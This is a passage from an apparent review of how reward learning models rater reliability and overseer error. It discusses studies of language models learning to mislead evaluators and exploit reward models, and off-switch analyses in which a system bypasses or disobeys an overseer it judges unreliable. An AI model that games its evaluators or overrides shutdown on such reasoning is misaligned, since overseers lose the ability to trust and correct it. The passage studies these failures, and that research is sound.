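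This is good evidence that developers can't screen raters by background. It is weaker evidence against reliability scores like those of Huang and colleagues, which come from a rater's own record rather than demographics. A variance of 0.008 is a standard deviation of about 0.09. Each rater had about 23 ratios on average, and if the remaining errors are independent, averaging that many leaves a typical error of only about 0.03. The differences between raters are therefore small, but developers may be able to measure them.

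The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. A careful rater who scores a mild prompt 20 and a severe prompt on the same theme 90 raises their ratio. Some themes may contain a wider range of prompts, so the prompts could account for part of the large difference between themes.

Asking a rater the same question twice is a more direct test. If the rater picks the better answer 73% of the time and judges independently each time, the two answers will match in 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, of cases. For a rater who is right 90% of the time, they will match in 82%. If the rater's errors are purely random, a developer can calculate β times the gap from the match rate without knowing which answer is better.

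Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. That is cheap, but it gives only a rough estimate of each rater's reliability. With 20 repeats and a true match rate of 80%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about 9 percentage points in either direction. The estimate would be good enough to identify people who answer at random, but not to rank the others.

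Repeated ratings also can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developers meant something broader, and so would pass any consistency check.

Favouring consistent raters can change what a model learns about values as well as reducing noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether this would produce a better reward model. The stricter verdicts might be right, but consistency alone doesn't show that they are.

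### A β for each question

Some questions are hard for nearly everyone. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They were much less likely to prefer the same answer again if they had first called it "slightly better" rather than "much better". The standard formula already predicts this when two answers are close in quality, so a question needs a separate β only if it is hard for some other reason.

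Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two jokes may be almost equally funny, while two pieces of medical advice may differ enormously in quality, though only a specialist would notice the dangerous one. Raters might split 60:40 on both pairs. That split fits a quality gap of 0.4 if β, the raters' reliability, is 1, or a gap of 4 if they can barely see the difference and β is 0.1. A standard reward model treats both pairs as close calls, so it underrates the differences that raters find hardest to notice.

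When some comparisons are easier than others, a reward model can rank answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious only next to B. The majority is right on every pair, but a standard reward model gives each answer a single score, and B's easy wins over C raise its score above A's.

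Collecting more comparisons doesn't reveal the raters' values, because any set of values can fit the same choices if β and the raters' default habits can vary from pair to pair. Knowing β for each question would allow a correction, but the number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/β², so a question with a tenth of the usual β would need about a hundred times as many.

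Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The votes contained circular patterns that were larger than chance would explain and that no single set of scores can reproduce. Uneven attention would cause such patterns, but so would groups of voters with different tastes.

Information about difficulty has to come from somewhere other than the choices. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the standard formula to account for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their real preferences. The work was a response to reward models that put too much weight on length or on agreeing with the user, and too little on facts. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing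 methods did.

Signals of difficulty such as time spent are ambiguous, because a quick answer may mean that the pair was easy or that the rater didn't read it. Using a single β for a question assumes that everyone who answered it was equally reliable, including raters who weren't misled by it.

### A β for each judgement

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter and colleagues, gives different values of β to people who chose different answers to the same question. In one of its examples, the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist activist. Most pick the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. The method assigns a low β to people who pick the second answer and a high β to those who pick the first.

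A language model acts as the judge. It compares the two answers and gives the chosen one a score D, from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to reflect a cognitive bias. The judgement then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the score at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A score of 0.3 therefore gives a β of 0.95, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

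The main experiment used about 29,000 questions on 29 kinds of bias, each with a correct answer and an answer that fits the bias. Horter and colleagues generated the labels instead of collecting them from human raters, and three quarters of the labels marked the biased answer as better. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a small language model. Before this training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows its accuracy after training with different mixtures of labels.

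| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β = 1 | β for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When wrong labels outnumbered correct ones three to one, random β values and fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as a fixed value of 1. The fixed-β model's accuracy fell to 1.8%, far below the 25% of labels that were correct, because training pushes a model towards whichever answer has the higher score. A second small model improved from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. On a smaller dataset with 21 test questions, the method reached 49%, compared with about 10% for a fixed β, but its 8-point gain over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

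### Four labels, worked through

Suppose raters compare two answers to one question four times, choosing the biased answer three times and the correct answer once. Let g be the value of the correct answer minus the value of the biased one. With β = 1 throughout, the best fit predicts a one-in-four chance of choosing the correct answer, so g = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10 and the reward model ranks the biased answer higher.

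Now suppose the judge spots the bias and the three biased labels get β = 0.1. The best fit is the g at which the pull of the correct label equals the combined pull of the biased ones:

1/(1 + exp(g)) = 3 × 0.1 / (1 + exp(−0.1g))

The solution is about +1.64, so the correct answer now ranks higher, although it is still outvoted three to one.

This calculation puts β inside the logistic function, where it multiplies the gap in value. Horter and colleagues call β a weight on each judgement, but the training formula in their appendix also puts it inside the function. A true loss weight would be outside the function and multiply the whole penalty for a wrong prediction, as Huang and colleagues' weights do. The next table gives the best-fitting g under both versions.

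| β of the three biased labels | β of the correct label | g with β inside | g with β as a loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | +1.64 | +1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −10.99 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −3.90 | −3.40 |

When the judge is right, the two versions differ little, and in both the correct answer comes out ahead once the β of the biased labels drops below one third. They give different results when all four labels get β = 0.1. As a loss weight, a low β makes these votes count less than votes on other questions, without changing the verdict on this one. Inside the logistic, it means that the raters could barely tell the answers apart, so a three-to-one majority is evidence of a very large gap between them. Doubting all the raters equally then makes the gap in favor of the wrong answer about ten times as large, if nothing else limits the scores.

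That is also why setting a separate β for each question can't correct a bias that most raters share. g remains negative whatever value β takes. When Horter and colleagues based β only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy on the smaller dataset was 9.4%, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed β.

In the last row, the judge mistakenly treats the biased labels as reliable and the correct one as unreliable, which more than triples the biased answer's lead.

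### How much depends on the judge

The method's gain over the fixed β varied with how well the judge recognised each bias. The gain was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and at most 1 point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

A poor judge didn't make the results worse than a fixed β did, which Horter and colleagues find encouraging, but the fixed-β model averaged under 2%, so the results could hardly have been worse. They also added noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time, and found that the changes to β still did more good than harm on average. That test compared β values without training new models, so the results for individual biases are a better guide.

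The method also used outside information about which answers were correct. The judge was consistently wrong on some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct from biased answers on questions with known answers. Real projects could probably collect a few hundred labelled examples, but only for biases that someone had already identified.

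The test made the judge's task unusually close to answering the question. Every pair contained one correct and one biased answer, so identifying the biased answer also identified the correct one. After the reversals, the judge identified the biased answer in 82% of validation pairs, whereas the trained model chose the correct answer on 67.6% of test questions. The paper omits the obvious comparison, which is to ignore the simulated raters and train on the judge's choices alone. Accuracy fell as the share of biased labels rose, so the raters may have hurt accuracy more than they helped it in this experiment.

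### What counts as a correct judgement

Replacing human agreement with a judge model raises the question of how reliable the judge is. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, point out that judge models differ substantially in reliability, and that treating them all alike can increase confidence in wrong results as data accumulates. They therefore estimate each judge's reliability together with the quality of the models it compares, without known answers. This method still relies on agreement, but among AI systems. Judges that learned from similar text may share blind spots, which their agreement would hide.

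Developers can instead check a judge against human ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues warn that this passes on any faults in those ratings. If people score a routine greeting more or less at random, matching their scores doesn't show that the judge is reliable.

Checking raters against known answers avoids this circularity. It can reveal errors that every rater shares, errors that one rater always repeats, and cases in which a lone dissenter is right. But known answers exist mainly for questions of fact, logic and arithmetic, where developers need raters least because they could train on the answers directly. A rater's accuracy on these questions also may not predict how well they judge tone or tact.

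Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic for a language model to overrule what people say they prefer. They respond that they overrule preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, because probability theory settles which answer is right. It doesn't apply to a rater who always prefers the shorter answer, because no experiment can show whether that preference is a bias or a taste.

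## Whether a learned overseer model copies the mistakes it should correct

A learned overseer model learns about human error from the same people whose errors it is supposed to correct, and it can copy those errors in three ways. First, it can count whatever an overseer wrongly approved as something they wanted. Second, it can treat a correction as a mistake and give less weight to the one rater who noticed a problem than to those who missed it. Third, when designers use the model to train an AI system, that system can produce more of what the model wrongly approves, and people's reactions to those outputs become data for the next version of the model.

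### Mistakes treated as values

Suppose an overseer reviews programs that an AI system has written. They run a few visible tests and approve every program that passes, including some with bugs that the tests miss. The overseer may want correct code and not notice the bugs, or they may only want code that passes the visible tests. Both accounts predict the same approvals, so even ten thousand approvals wouldn't change the odds between them. An overseer model that includes beliefs, like the one Lang and Forré propose, can represent an overseer who misses bugs, but the approvals aren't evidence for that account over the other.

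The two accounts of what the overseer wants predict different answers when somebody shows the overseer a bug in an approved program and asks again. Suppose an overseer who values only passing tests would still approve 95% of the time, and one who wants correct code would still approve 5% of the time. Each withdrawn approval then multiplies the odds in favour of "wants correct code" by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the system started at 100 to 1 in favour of "wants passing tests", one withdrawal reduces this to about 5 to 1. A second brings the total factor to 19 × 19 = 361, which makes the odds about 3.6 to 1 in favour of "wants correct code".

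The reviewer has to explain the bug to the overseer without changing the tests. If the reviewer adds a test that the program fails, an overseer who cares only about tests and one who cares whether the program works will both withdraw approval, and their responses won't show which is which.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports an experiment close to this example. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers trained a language model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to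 45.7%. Some of the new programs were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote.

The students' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether the code passed the two easiest tests, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between one student's verdicts and another's. They correlated at only 0.49 with whether it passed the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem. An algorithm that had to choose one of these two criteria as the students' reward function, and had no model of missed bugs, would therefore choose passing the easy tests, even though the researchers had asked for correct verdicts and paid more for them.

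Because the researchers wrote this reward by hand, the experiment shows what happens once a system has the wrong account of its overseers, but not how often a learning algorithm would arrive at that account. Wen and colleagues also tested a learned reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, on questions about long passages of text. Approval rose by 9.4 points, again with little change in correctness, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

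### Accurate predictions from a wrong model

Testing how well the overseer model predicts new behaviour can fail to catch such a mistake. Shah and colleagues found direct evidence of this in their grid experiments. They tested each version of their method on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, and measured how often it correctly predicted the demonstrator's moves. The table compares this accuracy with the reward an optimal planner earned by pursuing the inferred values. All figures are for the demonstrator who really was optimal.

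| Version | Moves predicted | Attainable reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network trained on known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network and rewards trained together from a near-optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network and rewards trained in turns, without that start | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Network and rewards trained together, without that start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

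The most accurate predictor received almost no reward, while the least accurate received nearly the maximum. Algorithm 2 and the version trained in turns differ by less than a point in accuracy but by more than 90 points in reward.

This can happen because a network trained together with a reward map can assign its own meanings to the map's values. It might learn that the demonstrator walks towards squares marked −5. Its predictions will be good, but an optimal planner given the same map will avoid those squares. This is a practical case of the impossibility theorem.

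Shah and colleagues explain the exact planner's poor predictions by noting that several moves are often equally good, so even a correct model can't predict which one the demonstrator will make. The networks probably learned how the demonstrator broke these ties, which improves prediction but reveals nothing about values.

The version that trained everything together without a near-optimal start earned 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, with the same margin of error each time. This calls for caution, because either the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour the network was given, or the published table contains a mistake.

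Accuracy is also a weak check on reward models for language models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of the labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping about 16% was enough to halve the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers for the smaller of the two models.

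With half the labels swapped, the reward model was no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 answers, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. The scores it gave its picks still rose as the number of candidates grew. Wu swapped the labels at random in this test, but a bias that most raters share could be even harder to detect, because it would also affect the test labels, and a reward model that copied it would be marked correct.

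### Corrections treated as mistakes

Huang and colleagues' reliability scores come from Dawid and Skene's method, which alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each rater's error rates. It usually starts with the majority's answers. It then revises them by multiplying the evidence from each rater's vote, which makes sense only if raters err independently among questions with the same right answer.

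Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs. On 80 ordinary pairs, each rater picks the correct answer 90% of the time. On the other 20, the wrong answer sounds more confident, so nine raters pick it 90% of the time, while the tenth still picks the correct answer 90% of the time.

The majority is nearly always right on the ordinary pairs and nearly always wrong on the other 20. When the method scores the raters against the majority, it gets their accuracy backwards:

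| | Correct on 80 ordinary pairs | Correct on 20 misleading pairs | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 72 | 2 | 74% | 90% |
| The tenth rater | 72 | 18 | 90% | 74% |

The error persists in the next step. On a typical misleading pair, eight of the nine pick the wrong answer, and the ninth and tenth pick the correct one. With the estimated accuracies, the odds for the wrong answer are 9⁸ × (1/9) × (0.26/0.74), or about 1.7 million to 1. The verdicts and scores therefore stay the same, and more pairs of the same kind would only make the scores more precise.

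A Boltzmann model with a separate β for each rater and one shared reward function has the same problem. If every pair had a reward gap of 1, the nine raters would each get a β of about 2.2 and the tenth about 1.05, so the most accurate rater's vote would count about half as much as anyone else's.

Even with the true accuracies, 74% for the nine and 90% for the tenth, the method would favour the wrong answer on the same pair by about 170 to 1. It treats the eight votes as separate evidence, when they are closer to one piece of evidence repeated eight times.

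Statisticians measure this repetition with an effective number of raters. If k raters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their judgements reduces error about as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent raters would. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. For removing bias, they are worth only about 1.1 evaluators. Their random errors are independent, however, and averaging cuts these to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The panel's verdicts become much steadier but remain almost as biased as a single member's.

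*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much AI judges' mistakes overlap. Nine language models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

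On these items, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%). Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires known answers, beat the majority vote by only 0.2 points. Better weights didn't help much in the ten-rater example either. On another of Kohli's datasets, Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote by 0.8 points.

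Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so the study can't detect an error that most of them made. Simulated panels of ten human labels were about as informative as four to six independent labels. But Kohli built those panels by drawing from everyone's pooled answers, which hides any habits that particular people share.

No formula can detect an error that all judges share by using their scores alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for AI judges that give numerical scores, and the same algebra applies to people. If every judge gives an answer 8 points, the answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and every judge overrated it by 3. Lowering the answer's true quality and raising every judge's error by the same amount changes neither the scores nor the disagreement between judges. Telling the two explanations apart requires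 outside evidence or a further assumption.

Developers can also discard dissent before they fit any model, by selecting judges who agree with a panel. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that one examiner gave 1 point and two others gave 7 and 8. An AI judge that shared the first examiner's reading would agree less with the panel's average, so a developer selecting for agreement would reject it. The rules didn't settle which reading was right, so the developer would be deciding a legal question without anyone having argued it.

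### When the trained system shapes the data

Training that relies on an estimate of an overseer's reliability can make that estimate out of date. Suppose 10% of the programs that pass an overseer's tests contain hidden bugs, so an approval is right 90% of the time. Training then rewards passing those tests, and the share of passing programs with hidden bugs rises to 40%. The overseer is as careful as before, but an approval is now right only 60% of the time. An overseer model fitted to the earlier programs will greatly overestimate how often the new approvals are right.

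The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how large this change can be. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% on the original model's programs to 45.7% on the trained model's programs. If their errors had been equally likely in both directions, a verdict on the trained model's programs would have carried about a fifth as much evidence, so it would have taken four or five independent verdicts to match one on the original model's programs.

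Refitting the overseer model on new reactions should help if people notice what has gone wrong. For example, if every reply starts with the same word, raters will soon get tired of it, and their ratings will correct the model. But if the flaw is a hidden bug, their approvals will make the model more confident in its mistake.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refitting with a simulated rater that never misses anything. The rater was a large reward model whose preferences they treated as the truth. In each of four rounds, the rater compared answers from the latest language model, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model on the comparisons and then trained the language model again. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed over the rounds, mostly in the first three, but some of it remained after the fourth.

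Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original language model in each round was the most reliable approach, because a model that had learned to exploit the reward was hard to repair. These results give some support to refitting, but they don't show what happens when the rater misses the same errors as the reward model.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried to repair a reward model after finding out how a language model had exploited it. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. As the language model trained against it, its reward scores kept rising, but its results on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of replies started with "Okay". Many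 also ended with several questions packed into one, or with a choice between two options.

A second AI model had identified 20 such habits during a separate run. To retrain the reward model, the researchers paired replies that showed at least one habit with replies to the same prompt that showed none. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original set of about 30,000. A language model trained against the new reward model also exploited it, mostly in different ways, and its benchmark results again rose and then fell. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% afterwards, so this standard check did little to reveal either failure.

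The result suggests that repairing known faults in a reward model leaves others that a system can find. It is weaker evidence about refitting on human reactions, because no psychologist rated the new pairs. The researchers also required each preferred reply to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, which could have carried the old model's remaining faults into the new one. They retrained only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw improvement over several rounds.

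Baldo and colleagues had more success when they penalised new habits as they appeared during training. Over the last quarter of training, the benchmark score averaged 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without them. But this method relies on the second AI model to decide which habits are undesirable, so someone still has to supply the normative assumption.

### Ways to catch a copied mistake

Calibration data are the most direct remedy for the ten raters' reversed scores. In an ordinary rating project described in *Play Favorites* (2025), a more experienced team labelled a random sample of 210 prompts and answers, and the regular raters matched those labels 91% of the time on average. With 210 items, chance would typically move each rater's measured accuracy by two or three points, far less than the 16-point gap between the tenth rater and the others.

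This works only if the known answers are right. If the experienced team also favoured confident answers, its labels would be wrong on the misleading pairs, and the tenth rater would look careless again. Afrin and Shihab show that even random errors in a reference score are a problem, because they appear in every judge's measured error and so look exactly like a bias that the judges share. Using two references with unrelated errors solves this problem. Afrin and Shihab recommend references of different kinds, such as an automatic checker and a separate AI judge, because two similar language models may share mistakes.

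Asking overseers to judge again after learning of a flaw doesn't require a full set of right answers, but somebody has to find the flaw first. The overseer may also withdraw approval simply because a reviewer sounds sure of the bug. Two such withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that the overseer wants correct code. Designers could test for this by sometimes reporting a bug that doesn't exist. If the overseer rejects sound programs just as readily, the withdrawals reflect trust in the reviewer.

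An experiment by Wu gives another reason to be careful with second judgements. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. This suggests that what people say about an earlier choice can depend on what they are told they chose. The experiment didn't directly test informed re-judgement, because the page didn't show both answers side by side and nobody told participants about a flaw.

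Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the correct answers are unknown. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked pairs of AI models to judge claims and their opposites, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake, because the claims can't both be true.

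Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check finds six shared errors and misses four. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It can't catch people or models that are consistently wrong. For example, the nine raters who like confident answers would pick them regardless of the order in which the answers appeared.

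Designers can also use one set of data to learn how reliable an overseer is and another to learn what the overseer values. Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1 does this by learning the planner from tasks with known rewards, which keeps the reward map from becoming a code that only the planner can decode. Splitting ordinary ratings in half wouldn't prevent this, because the first half would have no known rewards to learn from. Designers must also assume that overseers make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets. A programmer who spots bugs in short exercises may miss them in a long program and approve it, and a planner learned from the exercises would treat that approval as informed.

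Another safeguard is to fit several models to the same feedback and ask people for help when the models disagree. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained a group of preference models and two language models that search for disagreements among them. One language model writes an answer meant to cause little disagreement, and the other is given that answer and writes an alternative meant to cause as much as possible. In tests with simulated preferences, this search produced more pairs of answers on which the group's average prediction was wrong, which people could then label.

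The group can also agree on a wrong preference, as Formenti and colleagues acknowledge. If every member learned from approvals of programs with hidden bugs, they may all give high scores for passing tests and so not disagree. Designers would have to think of "wants correct code but misses bugs" and add it as an explicit alternative. The drawback of keeping that alternative is that the system has to ask for help or hold back whenever the explanations recommend different actions.

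### Fixed models absorb biases too

A fixed overseer model also treats an overseer's mistake as something the overseer values if it can't represent the mistake any other way. With β set to 1 and no account of missed bugs, the standard formula can explain the approved programs only by giving them high rewards. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how standard reward models learn to reward length, an agreeable tone or flattery when these often appear in the answers that raters prefer. With a fixed β, Horter and colleagues' language model likewise repeated the biases in its labels.

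A reward model can develop a stronger bias than its raters have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that each isolated one suspect feature. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. On average, the suspect features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked.

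For the ten raters, a fixed model does less damage than a model learned without calibration data. The fixed model counts every vote equally, and about 82% of votes on the misleading pairs go to the wrong answer, so it estimates a gap of about 1.5 in that answer's favour. Dawid and Skene's method turns the same votes into near certainty that the wrong answer is better. But a learned model can do better than the fixed one if its calibration pairs include both right and wrong confident answers. The nine raters pick the confident answer either way, so the model can learn that their votes on such pairs carry almost no information. The tenth rater's vote then puts the odds at about 9 to 1 in favour of the correct answer.

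## How the reliability estimate decides when a system accepts correction

A system's estimate of its overseer's reliability also affects whether it lets the overseer stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this with a simple game. A system wants to do what is best for an overseer and has an action in mind, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to them. Call that value U, which is negative if the action would do harm. The system has three options:

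- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The overseer then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the system off, which is worth 0.

Without the overseer, the system can do no better than max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the average value it expects. A perfect overseer allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

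E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The gain is positive whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting alone is worth 7 − 3 = 4. Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 7, because the overseer blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

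### What an overseer's errors change

Now suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

which beats acting alone only if e is below 0.3. If the system puts e at 0.4, it values deferring at 3 and acts alone. If e is really 0.1, deferring would have been worth 6, so the mistake costs 2. In terms of the Boltzmann model, the system has assumed a β of about 0.04 for an overseer whose β is about 0.22.

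The limit of 0.3 is also the system's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a system defers only if it expects the overseer to err less often than it would itself. A system that is 95% sure of its action will therefore bypass any overseer it expects to err more than 5% of the time. The system grows more confident as it learns what the overseer values, so deference can end even if the reliability estimate never changes. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". In its example, a system convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream attributes their request for chocolate to a bias.

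The limit can be much stricter when the stakes are uneven. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), the assistant Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob stops asking once e passes about 1.2%. The limit is this low because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a mistaken approval loses only 5.

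Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then decide for itself, but that wouldn't help her. At an error rate of 2%, a "no" leaves only a 16% chance that she wants the hotel, but Rob still values the booking at about +2.8, so it books the hotel anyway.

The kind of error the overseer makes also matters. In the first example, an overseer who never blocks a good action but approves every harmful one makes deferring worth 4, the same as acting alone. One who catches every harmful action but blocks half of the good ones makes it worth only 3.5. When a system would otherwise act, only needless stops give it a reason to bypass the overseer, since wrong approvals let it do what it would have done anyway. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a system shuts down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the overseer never requests shutdown needlessly.

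Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a system whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the chance that the overseer overrules the system's best guess, and s is how much, on average, the chance of approval rises for each extra unit of value. The first term is what the system gains because the overseer's decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if the overseer overruled it at random. If σ is 0, the system is certain and has nothing to gain from the switch, so any chance of a mistaken override is a reason to bypass it. They think bypassing it is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

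Making the system less certain strengthens its incentive to defer, but can also make it less useful. In simulations, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### The gains from disobeying an imperfect person

A system that follows every order can do no better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a system with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and then does what seems best. It proves that the best possible system always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, the system does better by sometimes disobeying. The less rational the person is, the more the system eventually gains from this. But the gain also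 takes longer to appear, because noisy orders reveal less about preferences.

A wrong β doesn't change the behaviour of a system that picks the preferences that make the past orders most probable, because it only rescales that system's estimates. The theoretically best system also uses a prior over preferences, so a wrong β can change what it does. A wrong β can also change the result of the off-switch calculation, which compares the overseer's answer with the value the system has already assigned to the action.

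The system without a prior also follows a person's first order if any preferences would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues regard this as giving people the benefit of the doubt. The system becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders it estimates to be best.

Leaving something the person cares about out of the model does more damage than a wrong β. Suppose a travel assistant's model includes only price and speed, but its user needs stations without stairs. The user's orders will look erratic, and the assistant will override them with fast, cheap routes that the user can't take. In simulations, systems with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a system that always obeyed. Systems with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

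Milli and colleagues therefore propose a trial period. The system obeys the first few orders and checks whether the preferences inferred from each order alone would have led it to the same action. If they would often have led to a different one, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. A trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no long-run harm when they weren't. However, the simulated people made only Boltzmann errors, so the check hasn't been tested against a systematic bias. Milli and colleagues conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

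### When the system's own values are wrong

In the examples so far, the system's beliefs about the action were reasonable and only its view of the overseer was in doubt. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) looks at systems whose beliefs about value are wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and a system share a reward function that only the person knows.

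In Carey's main example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system calculate 54 instead of −50. The faulty system takes the risky action regardless of the person's orders or its beliefs about their preferences, because it values that action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and the person loses 50, and these losses outweigh everything the system can gain in the other 95%.

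Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that shutting down would lose a reward. Carey writes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure with only a trivial change to the example. This is a serious problem for the off-switch argument, whose appeal was that designers wouldn't have to specify values correctly. Neth similarly objects that designers who can't write down the right reward function probably can't write down the right prior over reward functions either.

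Carey also argues that the trial period can miss faults in how the system perceives its actions. Suppose the system records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial and then repeat the bad action forever, so it will never shut down if shutting down was the good action.

### Overseers who know less than the system

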